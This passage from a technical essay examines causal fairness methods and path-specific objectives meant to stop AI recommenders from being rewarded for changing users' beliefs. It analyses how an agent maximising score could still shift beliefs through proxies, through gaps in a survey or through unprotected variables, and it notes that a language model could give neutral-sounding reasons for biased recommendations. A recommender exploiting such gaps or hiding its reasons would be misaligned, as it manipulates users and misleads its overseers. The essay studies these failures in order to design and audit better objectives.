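Gonen and Goldberg (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Lipstick on a Pig* about word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in space. Two well-known methods reduced gender bias as their designers defined it, but the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender. According to an online summary, *lipstick on a pig*, a classifier could predict a word's gender association with 98% accuracy before debiasing and 88% or 96% afterwards, depending on the method.

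Later methods came with mathematical guarantees, but only against linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation. More flexible classifiers could still recover the attribute, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described the general problem as largely unsolved. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested flexible classifiers on three datasets after applying the best earlier method. The classifiers still identified race or gender 8 to 14 percentage points more accurately than chance. The paper's new method reduced their accuracy to about chance, but it often considerably weakened the model's other abilities.

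*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) presents a method that reduces this drawback. An encoder turns the original representation into a new one, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the original from the new representation and a label for the attribute. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the new representation can omit the attribute without making reconstruction harder. A penalty during training discourages any remaining statistical dependence between the new representation and the attribute.

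Simai and colleagues tested it on short biographies, trying to hide each person's gender while preserving which of 28 professions they had. Classifiers predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, close to chance in these data, and profession with about 74%. At the same level of erasure, accuracy on profession was 56% with Akbari and colleagues' method, or 61% if the method could use profession labels during erasure.

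The older finding that attributes always survive removal therefore no longer holds for the newest methods, at least on standard tests. The theoretical guarantee is more limited because it assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else worth preserving, and gender is not independent of profession. Simai and colleagues also say that erasure does not guarantee fairness.

Complete erasure also has a different aim from path-specific fairness. It deals with proxies by blocking every path from gender to the decision. If a representation has no statistical connection with gender, decisions based on it satisfy demographic parity. But the representation must then also lose any information about experience that differs on average between men and women, even if everyone considers the path through experience fair.

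### How proxies affect a path-specific objective

In hiring, a proxy gives the system information about a person that it should not use. A recommender may need to know what its users believe, but its designer worries that it will be rewarded for changing those beliefs. Carey and colleagues warn that removing the incentive to influence one variable has little practical effect if another variable is a proxy for it. An incentive to influence the proxy can then lead the agent to the same decisions.

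They warn that if a recommender is rewarded for predicted clicks, those predictions may already include the effect of changed opinions. To prevent this, they suggest training the predictor on data in which each user saw only one post, or using a predictor that treats posts as independent.

Two other kinds of proxy are harder to avoid. The designer may measure only part of the belief, or may fail to protect another variable that the same posts influence.

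### A survey that captures part of the belief

Suppose a developer surveys users to measure how much each item changes their beliefs. Survey answers are an effect of beliefs and do not cause clicks, so holding the answers fixed in the model would block nothing. The developer has to use the answers to estimate how much the users' beliefs changed, then remove the clicks that resulted from that change. If a survey asks whether vaccines are safe but not whether doctors are honest, the estimate will miss part of the change.

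In the earlier example, item H earned 3 clicks directly, while item S earned 1 directly and 6 by shifting a belief. If the survey captures a share c of the shift, the developer removes 6c clicks and the rest still count:

Score of S = 1 + 6(1 − c)

Item H still scores 3, so the agent prefers S when 1 + 6(1 − c) is greater than 3, or when c is below two thirds.

| Share of the belief change captured | Score of S | Score of H | Item shown |
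|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | S |
| One third | 5 | 3 | S |
| One half | 4 | 3 | S |
| Two thirds | 3 | 3 | Either |
| Five sixths | 2 | 3 | H |
| All | 1 | 3 | H |

A survey that captures half the change removes almost half of S's score but has no effect on what the user sees. The greater the reward for changing beliefs, the more of the change the survey has to capture. If the change were worth 20 clicks instead of 6, the survey would have to capture more than 90% of it before the agent preferred H.

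A high average can also mislead. Suppose there are ten items like S, and the survey captures the whole belief change for nine of them but only 20% for the tenth. On average, it captures 92% of the change. The nine items score 1 each, but the tenth scores 1 + 6 × 0.8 = 5.8, so the agent shows that one. An agent that maximises its score will tend to find the items whose influence the survey misses, even if the scores are its only information about the survey.

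Elazar and Goldberg's experiment suggests how to check for this. Their adversary's failure showed only that this adversary could no longer find the attribute. Similarly, if the survey used in training detects no belief change in the items an agent prefers, the agent may have found changes that the survey doesn't cover. A developer would learn more by asking different questions, for example in long interviews with a small sample of users. Given what Barrett and colleagues found, the developer should also check that any positive result holds for new users before treating it as a real leak.

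### Unprotected variables that change with the belief

Even a perfect survey would not stop the agent from shifting beliefs if the same posts also affect something the designer has not protected. Suppose item S also makes users anxious, increases their trust in the service and makes checking it a habit, and each effect earns one more click. With the belief path fully blocked, S now scores 1 + 3 = 4 and H scores 3, so the agent shows S and the user's belief still shifts.

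With only one of the three effects, S would have scored just 2, which would not have been enough. The hobbies and activities in Tan and colleagues' résumés combined in much the same way. A designer who checks unprotected variables one at a time could therefore judge each harmless and miss their joint effect.

In this example the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the belief, as the graphical test correctly shows. Its incentives are on anxiety, trust and habit. But if the posts that change these also change the belief, the belief changes just as it would if the agent had an incentive to change it. The harm is more systematic than an accidental side effect, because the reward consistently favours the kind of post that causes it.

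The designer would have to add the other variables to the delicate state, which would bring the score of S back to 1; a better belief survey would not help. Protecting anxiety this way is reasonable, but protecting trust is less clearly so, because a service can also earn trust by being good. Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender leaves loyalty unprotected, so it could in principle influence preferences through posts that also build loyalty.

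If the agent is a language model, its explanations may not reveal the substitution. A model could justify recommending an alarming post by calling it "timely" or "relevant", just as the models in Karvonen and Marks' tests gave neutral reasons for biased decisions.

### Variables downstream of the belief

A person's beliefs leave traces in the groups they join, the accounts they follow and the searches they make. If the causal graph is correct, a designer who protects the beliefs doesn't have to protect these traces too, even though someone with access to them could often guess the beliefs.

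Suppose all 6 extra clicks for item S come through online groups. Showing S shifts the user's belief, which leads the user to join two groups, and each group produces 3 clicks. To score S, the designer sets the belief to its reference value and recalculates everything that follows from it. In that calculation the user joins no groups, and S scores 1. The designer does not have to protect group membership separately, and the recommender still gets credit if a user joins a group for a reason unrelated to the belief.

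This is why the failure of anonymous hiring does not directly apply to path-specific objectives. Withholding a name leaves its earlier effect on the grade in place, but a path-specific objective changes the belief in the model and updates every variable after it. Chiappa and Gillam's fairness method has the same advantage because it recomputes the features that an unfair influence has altered.

The protection depends on recalculating correctly. If the designer holds the belief at its reference value but takes the number of groups from the user's actual record, S scores 1 + 3 × 2 = 7, so the block has no effect. The block can also fail if the graph includes an arrow from the item to the groups but mistakenly omits the one from the belief to the groups, because all 6 clicks then appear to come through a legitimate path.

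Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, explains that a classifier that is fair in the assumed graph can be unfair in use if the graph is wrong. He develops tools to calculate how unfair a classifier could become if hidden common causes missing from the graph had effects of a given strength.

A recommender's designer could do a similar calculation by varying the share of group membership that the model attributes to the belief. In this example the true share is 100%. If the model attributes a share s to the belief, S scores 1 + 6(1 − s), the same formula as for the incomplete survey. The agent would go back to showing S if that share fell below two thirds.

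## Can the effect to be blocked be measured?

Every method described so far removes an effect, so it depends on an estimate of the size of that effect. An effect is identified if researchers can calculate it from the available data or experiments and stated assumptions. Records of past decisions are often not enough to identify the effect along a particular path, and for some paths even unlimited experiments are not enough.

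### Two explanations of the same records

Many tests of fairness use only records of people's attributes, features, outcomes and predictions. Demographic parity is one. Another is equalized odds, which requires a predictor to have the same error rates in every group. Kilbertus and colleagues call such tests observational criteria, and they proved that no such test can generally detect unresolved discrimination.

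The proof uses a protected attribute A and an outcome Y, each either −1 or 1, and two features, X₁ and X₂. In the first set of equations, A affects X₁, X₁ alone determines the chance that Y is 1, and X₂ = X₁ − A. In the second set, A affects Y directly, so Y is 1 for 88% of one group and 12% of the other. X₂ is Y plus noise, and X₁ = A + X₂.

The best score is X₁ in the first case and A + X₂ in the second. In both cases, someone with A = 1 and X₁ = 1 has an 88% chance of a good outcome. If X₁ is a resolving variable, only the second score discriminates.

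Researchers can sometimes rule out one explanation by assuming faithfulness, which means that variables are unrelated in the data only where the graph implies it, not because two effects happen to cancel. However, Kilbertus and colleagues point out that violations of this assumption arise naturally when people design predictors, and their own repair for proxies works by cancelling one effect with another.

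An experiment would settle this case, because changing X₁ would change the outcome only under the first set of equations.

### When one variable is on two paths

Experiments have limits too. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) imagined an experimenter who can set any variables in the graph and observe all the others. In their example graph, AZT, a harsh AIDS drug, can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. The drug, the pneumonia and both treatments affect survival directly, but the headaches affect it only through the painkillers.

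Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without it. They can answer this question with experiments, but they cannot answer the same question about antibiotics, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. They would need to know the pneumonia a patient would have had with AZT for the direct path, and the pneumonia the same patient would have had without AZT for the path through antibiotics, but no experiment can show both.

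Experiments generally cannot identify a path-specific effect if the cause affects some variable along an allowed path and that variable affects the outcome along both an allowed path and a blocked one. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, because it would have to respond to one value of the cause on the allowed path and a different value on the blocked path. If there is no recanting witness and the noise terms are independent, experiments can identify the effect. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) extends the condition to graphs with hidden common causes.

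Path-specific objectives usually involve a recanting witness. In the earlier recommender example, the witness is visits, which lead directly to clicks and also shift the user's belief. The objective counts the first effect but not the second. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments cannot identify their objective beyond a single time step, although they reverse the theorem's condition when they cite it, writing that the effect is unidentifiable when no recanting witness exists.

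The earlier hiring example has the same problem. The effect along the route from gender to field of study to experience to score cannot be identified, because field of study also affects the score directly. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) analyses a graph of this shape, in which four routes lead from cause to outcome. Standard assumptions are enough to identify the effects along the direct route and the route through the second mediator alone. Identifying the effects along the two routes through the first mediator requires stronger assumptions.

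Avin and colleagues also show that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the cause. Fairness researchers can therefore avoid the problem by making the same judgment about every path through a variable. Nabi and Shpitser did this with the census data, as did Chiappa and Gillam. Both pairs counted every path through marital status as unfair.

This solution works less well for beliefs. In the example with visits, a designer could block only the arrow from the item to the belief, and experiments could then identify the effect. But the agent would still get credit for the belief change caused by the extra visit.

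### A case that no experiment can settle

A small invented model shows how completely experiments can fail. A recommender chooses between two layouts, A = 0 and A = 1. S is the topic that the user reads about, either 0 or 1. The user's belief Z about which topic matters more copies S. The system earns a reward of 1 if S and Z differ and 0 if they match. There are two possible accounts of how the layout affects the topic:

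- In model 1, a fair coin U decides the topic and the layout makes no difference, so S = U.
- In model 2, S = U under layout 0, but layout 1 flips the result. A user who would have read about topic 0 reads about topic 1, and the reverse.

Whichever layout an experimenter assigns, half the users read about each topic, their beliefs match what they read, and the reward is 0. If the experimenter sets the topic, the belief matches it and the reward is still 0. If the experimenter could set the belief and leave the topic alone, the belief and topic would differ half the time. Setting both determines the reward directly. Every experiment therefore gives the same results in both models.

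To find the effect of layout 1 with the belief path blocked, we need to know which topic the user would read about under layout 1 and what the same user would believe under layout 0.

| Model | Coin U | Topic under layout 1 | Belief under layout 0 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The reward under layout 0 is 0 in both models, so the path-specific effect is 0 in model 1 and 1 in model 2. An agent trained on this objective would be indifferent between the layouts in model 1 and would always choose layout 1 in model 2.

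The layout does nothing in model 1, which may make the example look like a trick. Avin and colleagues' own pair of models avoids this objection because the treatment has an effect in both. In each model, the variable that lies on two paths equals 1 in two thirds of cases without the treatment and in one third with it. The treatment changes this variable in every case in the first model, but in only a third of cases in the second. With one path blocked, the probability that the outcome is 0 is zero in the first model and one sixth in the second.

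Experiments show how common each value is under each action, but not how each person's value under one action pairs with their value under the other. Silva's argument about demographic parity depended on the same limitation.

Stronger assumptions can make the effect measurable. Avin and colleagues mention an exception for linear models, in which an action shifts everyone by the same amount. A designer could also assume that a layout never moves two users in opposite directions, which would rule out model 2 and make the effect 0. But the experiments fit model 2 just as well, so they don't support that assumption.

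### How much a hidden cause could matter

When fairness researchers cannot check an assumption, they often calculate how much their conclusions would change if it were false. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) does this for hidden confounding, meaning unrecorded causes shared by two variables.

They built a counterfactually fair predictor from the law school data. They assumed a causal graph in which race affects both earlier grades and the entrance exam score, grades also affect the exam score, and nothing else connects grades to the exam score. Like the earlier Level 3 predictor, this one used only the residuals. They then supposed that a hidden cause made the residuals correlated. They used this second model to generate the record each student would have had with a different race, and measured the average squared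 difference between the predictions for the real and counterfactual records.

Unfairness rose noticeably at small correlations, gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then more steeply again. The researchers suspect that slightly wrong equations caused the first steep rise and numerical instability caused the last. They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, using three measures of satisfaction at work to predict health and allowing hidden causes to connect all three.

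At every correlation they tried, the fair predictor remained less unfair than two ordinary predictors. This is encouraging, but the comparison is not quite like for like, because they scored the ordinary predictors by their distance from the fair predictor rather than by their response to counterfactual records. Someone also has to judge how strong a hidden correlation could plausibly be, because its strength usually can't be determined from the data.

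In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined three faults in the records themselves. The recorded outcome may be only a stand-in for what matters, as a conviction is for an offence. Some people may be missing from the data. A firm's other decisions may also affect the outcome, as when a bank's interest rates make some borrowers more likely to default. All 14 benchmark datasets they reviewed had at least one of these faults, and about 60% had all three.

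For a given amount of error, their software searches the causal models that fit the data and finds the best and worst possible fairness scores. They applied it to a predictor trained to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult census data. With 5% of recorded outcomes wrong and 5% of the population missing, the worst-case violation was as large as the measure allows. Demographic parity was more robust because it does not use outcomes.

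The worst case may be unlikely, and extra assumptions can narrow the range a great deal. But Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions give a false sense of security, and they advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible. A developer who measures users' beliefs with surveys should expect errors at least this large, so it would be sensible to check a path-specific objective in the same way.

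### Bounds

Researchers can also report a range for an effect they cannot identify. Wu and colleagues use optimisation to search for the smallest and largest path-specific effects consistent with the data.

Such a range can be too wide to be useful. In the layout example, some users could follow model 1 and the rest model 2, so any effect from 0 to 1 fits the experiments. In Avin and colleagues' example, however, the experiments rule out every probability above one sixth.

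*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) derives ranges for the share of people a treatment harms along each path. In one example, the direct effect lowers the outcome from 1 to 0 for half the population, and the indirect effect restores it to 1. For the other half, the direct effect raises the outcome from 0 to 1, and the indirect effect lowers it back to 0. Each path therefore harms half the population, although the treatment as a whole harms nobody.

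The average outcome in this example is one half at every step. From the averages alone, we can conclude only that the direct path harms somewhere between none and half of the population. If the records showed which half each person belonged to, we could calculate the exact share harmed. Yan and colleagues prove more generally that using recorded characteristics never widens the range and can narrow it. A recommender could mislead some users and inform others while average opinion stayed the same, and information about individual users would help reveal these effects.

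Their ranges still depend on an assumption that no experiment can check. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the value a person's mediator would take under one treatment must be unrelated to the outcome that person would have under the other.

### Three graphs from one dataset

Bounds and sensitivity analyses start from a causal graph, and researchers may also disagree about the graph. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard graph-learning procedures to the Adult data and looked for paths to salary from race, sex, age and marital status.

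| Procedure | Paths to salary in the learned graph |
|---|---|
| PC | Sex has a direct path and others through marital status, relationship, type of employer and weekly hours |
| GES | Sex has a direct path, and race has no path |
| FCI | Only marital status has a path whose direction is fully settled |

The three procedures make different assumptions. For example, FCI allows for hidden common causes and leaves an arrow's direction open when the data do not determine it. Its graph neither confirms nor rules out the graph that Nabi and Shpitser assumed when they estimated the unfair effect of sex in the same data. Zanna and colleagues also cite a 2026 comparison by Nagesh and colleagues, who found that choices about the graph's structure can affect an analysis of path-specific fairness.

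Zanna and colleagues propose that auditors record the graphs they considered, what those graphs leave out, and whether each finding holds across the plausible alternatives. An auditor who used GES could report that this procedure found no path from race to salary, but should not conclude that race has no effect on salary. A recommender's designer could keep a similar record. The earlier example of online groups depended on whether users joined because their beliefs had changed or because the item mentioned the groups. An auditor would want to see the agent's scores under the graph for each explanation.

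### Computing the effect in a simulation

Farquhar and colleagues respond to the identification problem by arguing that a designer can compute the objective in a simulation. The simulation can run the same user twice with the same coin toss, once under each layout, so the designer can see directly whether the topic flips.

They mention counterfactual independence as an assumption that holds in simulated environments. But according to *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020), a recanting witness leaves the effect unidentified even when the noise terms are independent, as they are in both layout models. The effect can be computed in the simulation because the designer knows the simulation's equations.

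But the result describes the simulated users. Models 1 and 2 are both possible simulations, and both match every experiment on real users, so a developer could not choose between them by testing them against real behaviour. The developer needs a model of how people form beliefs that is credible on other grounds. Farquhar and colleagues' policy baseline has a similar requirement. It was easy to meet in their recommender experiment because they had designed the simulated users to become slightly more interested in whatever they saw.

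A developer might use a language model to play the users. Because the objective depends on how opinions change, comparing the model's responses with those of real people in experiments would be a better test than checking that it gives the same opinions as they do. But even a perfect match in those experiments would not determine the path-specific effect.

Suppose the language model picks each topic with probability one half under either layout. The software draws a random number and takes the first topic on its list if the number is below one half. If the list has the same order under both layouts, the same random number gives the same topic, as in model 1. If the order is reversed under layout 1, the same number gives the other topic, as in model 2. The language model's probabilities are identical in both cases, so the effect depends on how the software orders the list.

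Farquhar and colleagues' practical methods partly avoid this difficulty. A designer can use the user's current belief, or draw one from the distribution expected under the default, instead of using the belief that this user would have held. In the layout example, a belief drawn independently of the user's coin would differ from the topic half the time. Both layouts would then score one half in both models, and the designer would not need to know which users flip.

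This score differs from the original objective, whose value for layout 1 is 0 or 1. To compute it, the designer must also know what reward would follow if a user's topic and belief did not match. In this example they always match unless someone sets the belief directly, which an experimenter cannot do to a real person.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate estimate of the substituted belief removes the incentive to influence beliefs, provided that the agent's action does not affect the estimate. Errors in the estimate change which other behaviour earns credit. In fairness problems, by contrast, a wrong estimate of the effect usually leaves some of the discrimination in place. The method loses this advantage if the designer is wrong about how beliefs produce reward, as in the example of online groups.

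### What an agent's behaviour reveals

A regulator might prefer to set these models aside and watch what a system does. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how much an observer could learn this way in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. In their setup, the observer sees the situations an agent faces, its decisions and the resulting utility, which is scaled from 0 to 1. The agent acts on an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions.

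They use this internal model to define the agent's counterfactual fairness gap, which is the utility a decision would have had for people in one group if they had belonged to another, minus the utility it has for them as they are. If the average utility for the group is m, the gap can be anywhere from −m to 1 − m, and observing the agent's behaviour cannot narrow that range.

If a lender's decisions have an average utility of 0.7 for women, the gap could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. This range always includes 0, so behaviour can never prove that the agent regards its decisions as unfair. Nor can behaviour ever show that the gap is close to 0, because the range is always 1 wide. The agent can make perfect predictions about actual women whatever its model implies about the same women had they been men.

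Behaviour gives more information about harm, which Bellot and colleagues define by comparing two decisions for the same person. If a default decision succeeds for 90% of people and an alternative for 80%, an agent that predicts both rates correctly must believe that the alternative harms between 10% and 20% of them. The observer can infer this range because the agent can try both decisions on similar people, whereas it cannot assign anyone a different gender.

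The layout example lies between these two cases. A recommender can try both layouts. But two agents, one using model 1 and the other model 2, could correctly predict the result of every experiment and still disagree about what layout 1 would earn if the belief were held back. So an auditor who wants to know what a path-specific agent gets credit for needs its training objective and the simulation behind it, as well as a log of what it showed users.

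## What does blocking a path cost?

Removing an effect might make decisions worse, even if the designer could measure it perfectly. In the fairness experiments described earlier, accuracy fell by between zero and ten percentage points. Theory suggests that the loss can be much larger, and that an AI system meant to inform people could lose any incentive to do so well.

### Statistical criteria that conflict with each other

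Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that several statistical fairness criteria generally cannot all hold at once. These are the best-known impossibility results in fairness, and they do not involve causation.

Suppose a college predicts which applicants will graduate. In one group of 100, 50 would graduate, and in another group of 100, only 20 would. In both groups, the college identifies 80% of the future graduates, and 80% of the applicants it expects to graduate do so. In the first group, it therefore expects 50 people to graduate and is wrong about 10 of them, which is 20% of the 50 who would not graduate. In the second group, it expects 20 to graduate and is wrong about 4, which is 5% of the 80 who would not. As long as graduation rates differ and the college wrongly expects some people to graduate, no useful prediction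 can make all three percentages equal between the groups.

These results force a choice between criteria, but they don't imply that any single criterion is harmful. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that enforcing even one causal criterion usually produces decisions that everyone in a broad class of decision makers would reject.

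### A simulated college

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that can admit half of them. A third of the applicants belong to a target racial group that has had fewer educational opportunities. In simplified notation, with Target equal to 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, the equations are:

Opportunity = 1 − Target + noise

Preparation = Opportunity + noise

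Score = 50 + 4 × Opportunity + 4 × Preparation + Opportunity × Preparation + noise

Better preparation makes an applicant more likely to graduate, but the college sees only race and test score. Its decision makers all value graduation and differ only in how much weight, if any, they give to diversity.

The simulation compared the best admissions rules under various causal definitions of fairness. For every definition, some other rule would have admitted more students from the target group and produced more graduates. Counterfactual fairness gave the most extreme result, because the best rule it allowed gave every applicant a 50% chance of admission, whatever their score or race. Path-specific fairness gave the same result when the only unfair path ran from race through opportunity and test score to the decision.

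The college could easily improve on this lottery by admitting the top-scoring half of each group, which would keep the racial mix the same but produce more graduates. It could then lower the target group's threshold slightly and raise the other group's, which would increase diversity while keeping most of the gain in graduates.

### How fairness turns into a lottery

Counterfactual fairness compares each applicant with a counterpart, the person they might have been had they belonged to the other group. Two applicants with the same race and score can have different counterparts because they may have reached that score in different ways. The definition therefore requires an applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance across all possible counterparts of someone with their race and score.

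Suppose the applicants with the best chance of admission are high scorers from the first group, at 90%. Their counterparts in the second group must then average 90%. Since nobody has a higher chance than that, every counterpart must have a chance of exactly 90%. If the counterparts include people with every possible score, everyone in the second group has a 90% chance. Low scorers from the first group must then have a 90% chance too, because all their counterparts are in the second group. Everyone therefore has the same chance, which must be 50% rather than 90% because the college can admit only half of the applicants.

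In Nilforoshan and colleagues' proof for the single path through test scores, each applicant's counterpart has the other race as well as a different score. If the college could use the applicant's actual race, as it could if the direct path were allowed, the averaging would equalise chances only within each race. The college would still have to ignore test scores.

Adding information that race does not affect lets the rule treat applicants differently from one another, but doesn't make it more sensible. For example, if the college also knew applicants' ages, a fair rule could admit people by age but would still have to ignore their scores.

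### What "almost every distribution" means

Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove that the problem extends beyond their simulation. For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness has a feasible alternative that every decision maker in the class would prefer.

If applicants come in three types, a distribution is a list of three proportions that add up to 1, and all such lists form a triangle. "Almost every" means the exceptions take up no area, like a line drawn across the triangle. The theorem uses an extension of this idea to infinitely many types.

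The proof compares the number of thresholds the college can set with the number of conditions they must meet. A policy that nobody in the class could improve on must admit the most promising applicants within each group, so one threshold per group describes it completely. The college has a limited number of places, so lowering one threshold means raising another. Fairness then adds more conditions than the thresholds can meet, except by a coincidence that a slight change in the population would undo.

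The theorem does not quantify how much better the alternative is, so a fair policy could be worse for everyone by only a handful of graduates. The theorem also has exceptions, two of which matter in practice.

### When the lottery disappears

The first exception is when race changes everyone's score by the same amount. If every member of the target group would have scored 8 points higher in the other group, each applicant has only one possible counterpart score, so no averaging is needed. The college can then set the target group's threshold 8 points lower, which satisfies counterfactual fairness and still rewards high scores.

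The simulated college would have been in exactly this position if its equations had not included the product Opportunity × Preparation. Moving an applicant out of the target group raises both opportunity and preparation by 1. Without the product, this would add 4 + 4 = 8 points to everyone's score. With the product, it adds 9 + Opportunity + Preparation, which differs between applicants with the same score.

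This helps explain why Kusner and colleagues' Level 3 predictor lost only about 5% in accuracy on the law school data. To build it, they assumed that race and sex shift everyone's grades and exam scores by fixed amounts. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform shifts are rare. However, Silva points out that no experiment can distinguish a uniform shift from one that varies between individuals but has the same overall distribution. The same evidence could therefore support either a sensible threshold or a lottery.

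The second exception arises when the definition compares averages over broad categories of applicants instead of over people with the same race and score. Nabi and Shpitser's constraint does this. The averaging argument then fails because high and low scorers in the same category can have different chances. Nilforoshan and colleagues say that such policies are typically still worse for everyone in the class, but their theorem as stated requires at least two categories, so it does not cover a single average over all applicants.

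### Whose preferences count

The theorem compares policies using the preferences of people who care about graduation and diversity. It leaves out people who think it wrong in itself for race to affect a decision along a certain path, and who could knowingly accept fewer graduates to prevent it. Graduation may also be a poor measure of merit if students from one group face discrimination at college. Silva argues that merely predicting a biased outcome "as is" can pervert the purpose of machine learning. He suggests that institutions could instead share the burden of failure, for example by helping students transfer to a course that suits them better.

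These objections weaken the claim that every reasonable person would reject a fair policy. But they don't make the lottery attractive, because few people who object to biased tests want colleges to ignore test scores.

In *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023) argue instead that restricting decisions for fairness implicitly changes the goal, and that it is better to change the goal openly. They consider a goal fair if someone who already knew an applicant's essential features would gain nothing by also learning the protected attribute. People have to decide which features are essential, much as they decide which variables are resolving.

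In the paper's simulation, a mathematics department admits half of 100,000 applicants, and the essential feature is a mathematics test. Subtracting 0.07 from the value of admitting each majority applicant made the goal fair.

| | Original goal | Modified goal |
|---|---|---|
| Students who graduate | 25,670 | 25,573 |
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority students who graduate | 5,067 | 5,461 |

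The department lost 97 graduates, or about 0.4%, and admitted 2,057 more minority students. This is a much smaller loss than under a lottery, but the modified goal is also weaker, because meeting it doesn't guarantee that race has no effect along any particular path.

### A price for each path

A designer who does want to block paths can at least find out what each one costs. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, define the path-specific excess loss as the increase in a predictor's average error when the designer blocks one more path:

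Excess loss = error with the extra path blocked − error without the extra block

In the earlier hiring example, Experience is 4 + 2 × Gender + U, and an employer's past scores are Experience + 3 × Gender. Suppose half the applicants are men, U has a variance of 1, and a predictor is meant to reproduce the scores. With no path blocked, it can do so perfectly.

If the designer blocks the direct path, the best predictor is Experience + 1.5. It is 1.5 points too high for every woman and 1.5 too low for every man, so its average squared error is 2.25. Plečko and Bareinboim also require each allowed path to keep its effect on the real outcome, which prevents the predictor from giving experience extra weight as a substitute for gender. If the designer also blocks the path through experience, the predictor can only give everyone the same score, and the error rises to 7.25.

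The price of a path depends on the order in which the designer blocks them:

| Order | Price of direct path | Price of path through experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path first | 2.25 | 5 | 7.25 |
| Experience first | 5.25 | 2 | 7.25 |
| Average | 3.75 | 3.5 | 7.25 |

Plečko and Bareinboim average the added error over all orders, then divide the reduction in the gap between groups by that average. Here, blocking the direct path removes 3 points of the gap and adds 3.75 units of error, or 0.8 points per unit. Blocking the path through experience removes 2 points and adds 3.5 units, or about 0.57 points per unit, so blocking the direct path reduces the gap more for each unit of added error.

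In a test of the method on the COMPAS data, accuracy meant how well a model ranks people who reoffend above people who do not. Blocking the path from race through criminal record and the current charge reduced accuracy by about 12% and the racial gap by 5%. Removing the association between race and the predictions that arises through age and gender reduced accuracy by about 6% and the gap by 3%. Blocking the direct path barely reduced accuracy.

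Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. They note that studies that find little or no tension often use criteria such as equalized odds, which a perfect predictor always satisfies.

However, these losses in accuracy are relative to the recorded outcome, which may itself be unfair. In the hiring example, blocking the direct path reduces accuracy only because the employer gave men three extra points in the past. The employer loses nothing worth keeping when a predictor leaves out that bonus.

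### Why the theorem does not carry over directly

A path-specific objective changes the agent's goal, as Jørgensen and colleagues recommend, and leaves the agent free to take any action, so the theorem about fair policies does not apply to it directly. The averaging argument does not apply either, because the objective does not require the agent to treat a person and their counterparts alike.

The theorem also applies only if everyone accepts the measure of success, but the designers of a path-specific objective already distrust the reward. In Farquhar and colleagues' ice-cream example, the designers want the agent to give up 9 of the 10 points it could earn.

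Blocking a path need not reduce the original reward by much. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender, all three versions of the objective gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training and added less than 15% to training time. That recommender could get clicks directly by showing people what they already liked, but some systems have no such direct route to reward.

### A tutor with nothing to gain

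Consider a tutor whose reward is the number of questions a student answers correctly in a test after the lesson. The lesson can affect the test only by changing what the student believes. If Z stands for the student's beliefs, the reward depends on Z alone, and the path-specific objective for a lesson a with default lesson ā is

Objective(a) = Reward(Z(ā)) − Reward(Z(ā)) = 0

The lesson *a* does not appear on the right-hand side, so every lesson has the same score. Suppose the default is no lesson, and the student would get 3 questions right without a lesson, 9 after a clear lesson and 1 after a misleading one.

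| Lesson | Ordinary reward | Reward with beliefs held at the default | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Misleading | 1 | 3 | 0 |

An ordinary agent would give the clear lesson, but the path-specific agent is indifferent between all three. A better default doesn't change this, because even if the default were an expert's lesson that led to 9 correct answers, the third column would contain 9s and the objective would still be 0. The same applies to a fact-checker whose reward is the accuracy of its readers' beliefs, and to any other system whose actions affect its reward only through beliefs. The betting game described earlier, in which neither player learned anything, is another case.

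Indifference also makes the agent sensitive to trivial rewards. If the tutor earned an extra 0.1 points for finishing early and the misleading lesson were the shortest, it would teach that lesson. An assistant that both books medical appointments and gives medical advice might book appointments well but give arbitrary advice, because only the bookings would earn it credit.

One remedy is to reward the answer itself instead of its effect on the person. A designer could reward a fact-checker when its verdict matches a trusted reference, and a tutor based on experts' grades of its explanations. The path from answer to reward then bypasses the user's beliefs, so the objective can score good answers above bad ones. If people do the grading, though, the designer also has to protect the graders' beliefs from manipulation.

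### Keeping beliefs where they were

A stricter proposal would require people's beliefs to stay as they would have been under the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish their method from attempts to hold a state constant, and a designer would understandably not want to hold beliefs constant.

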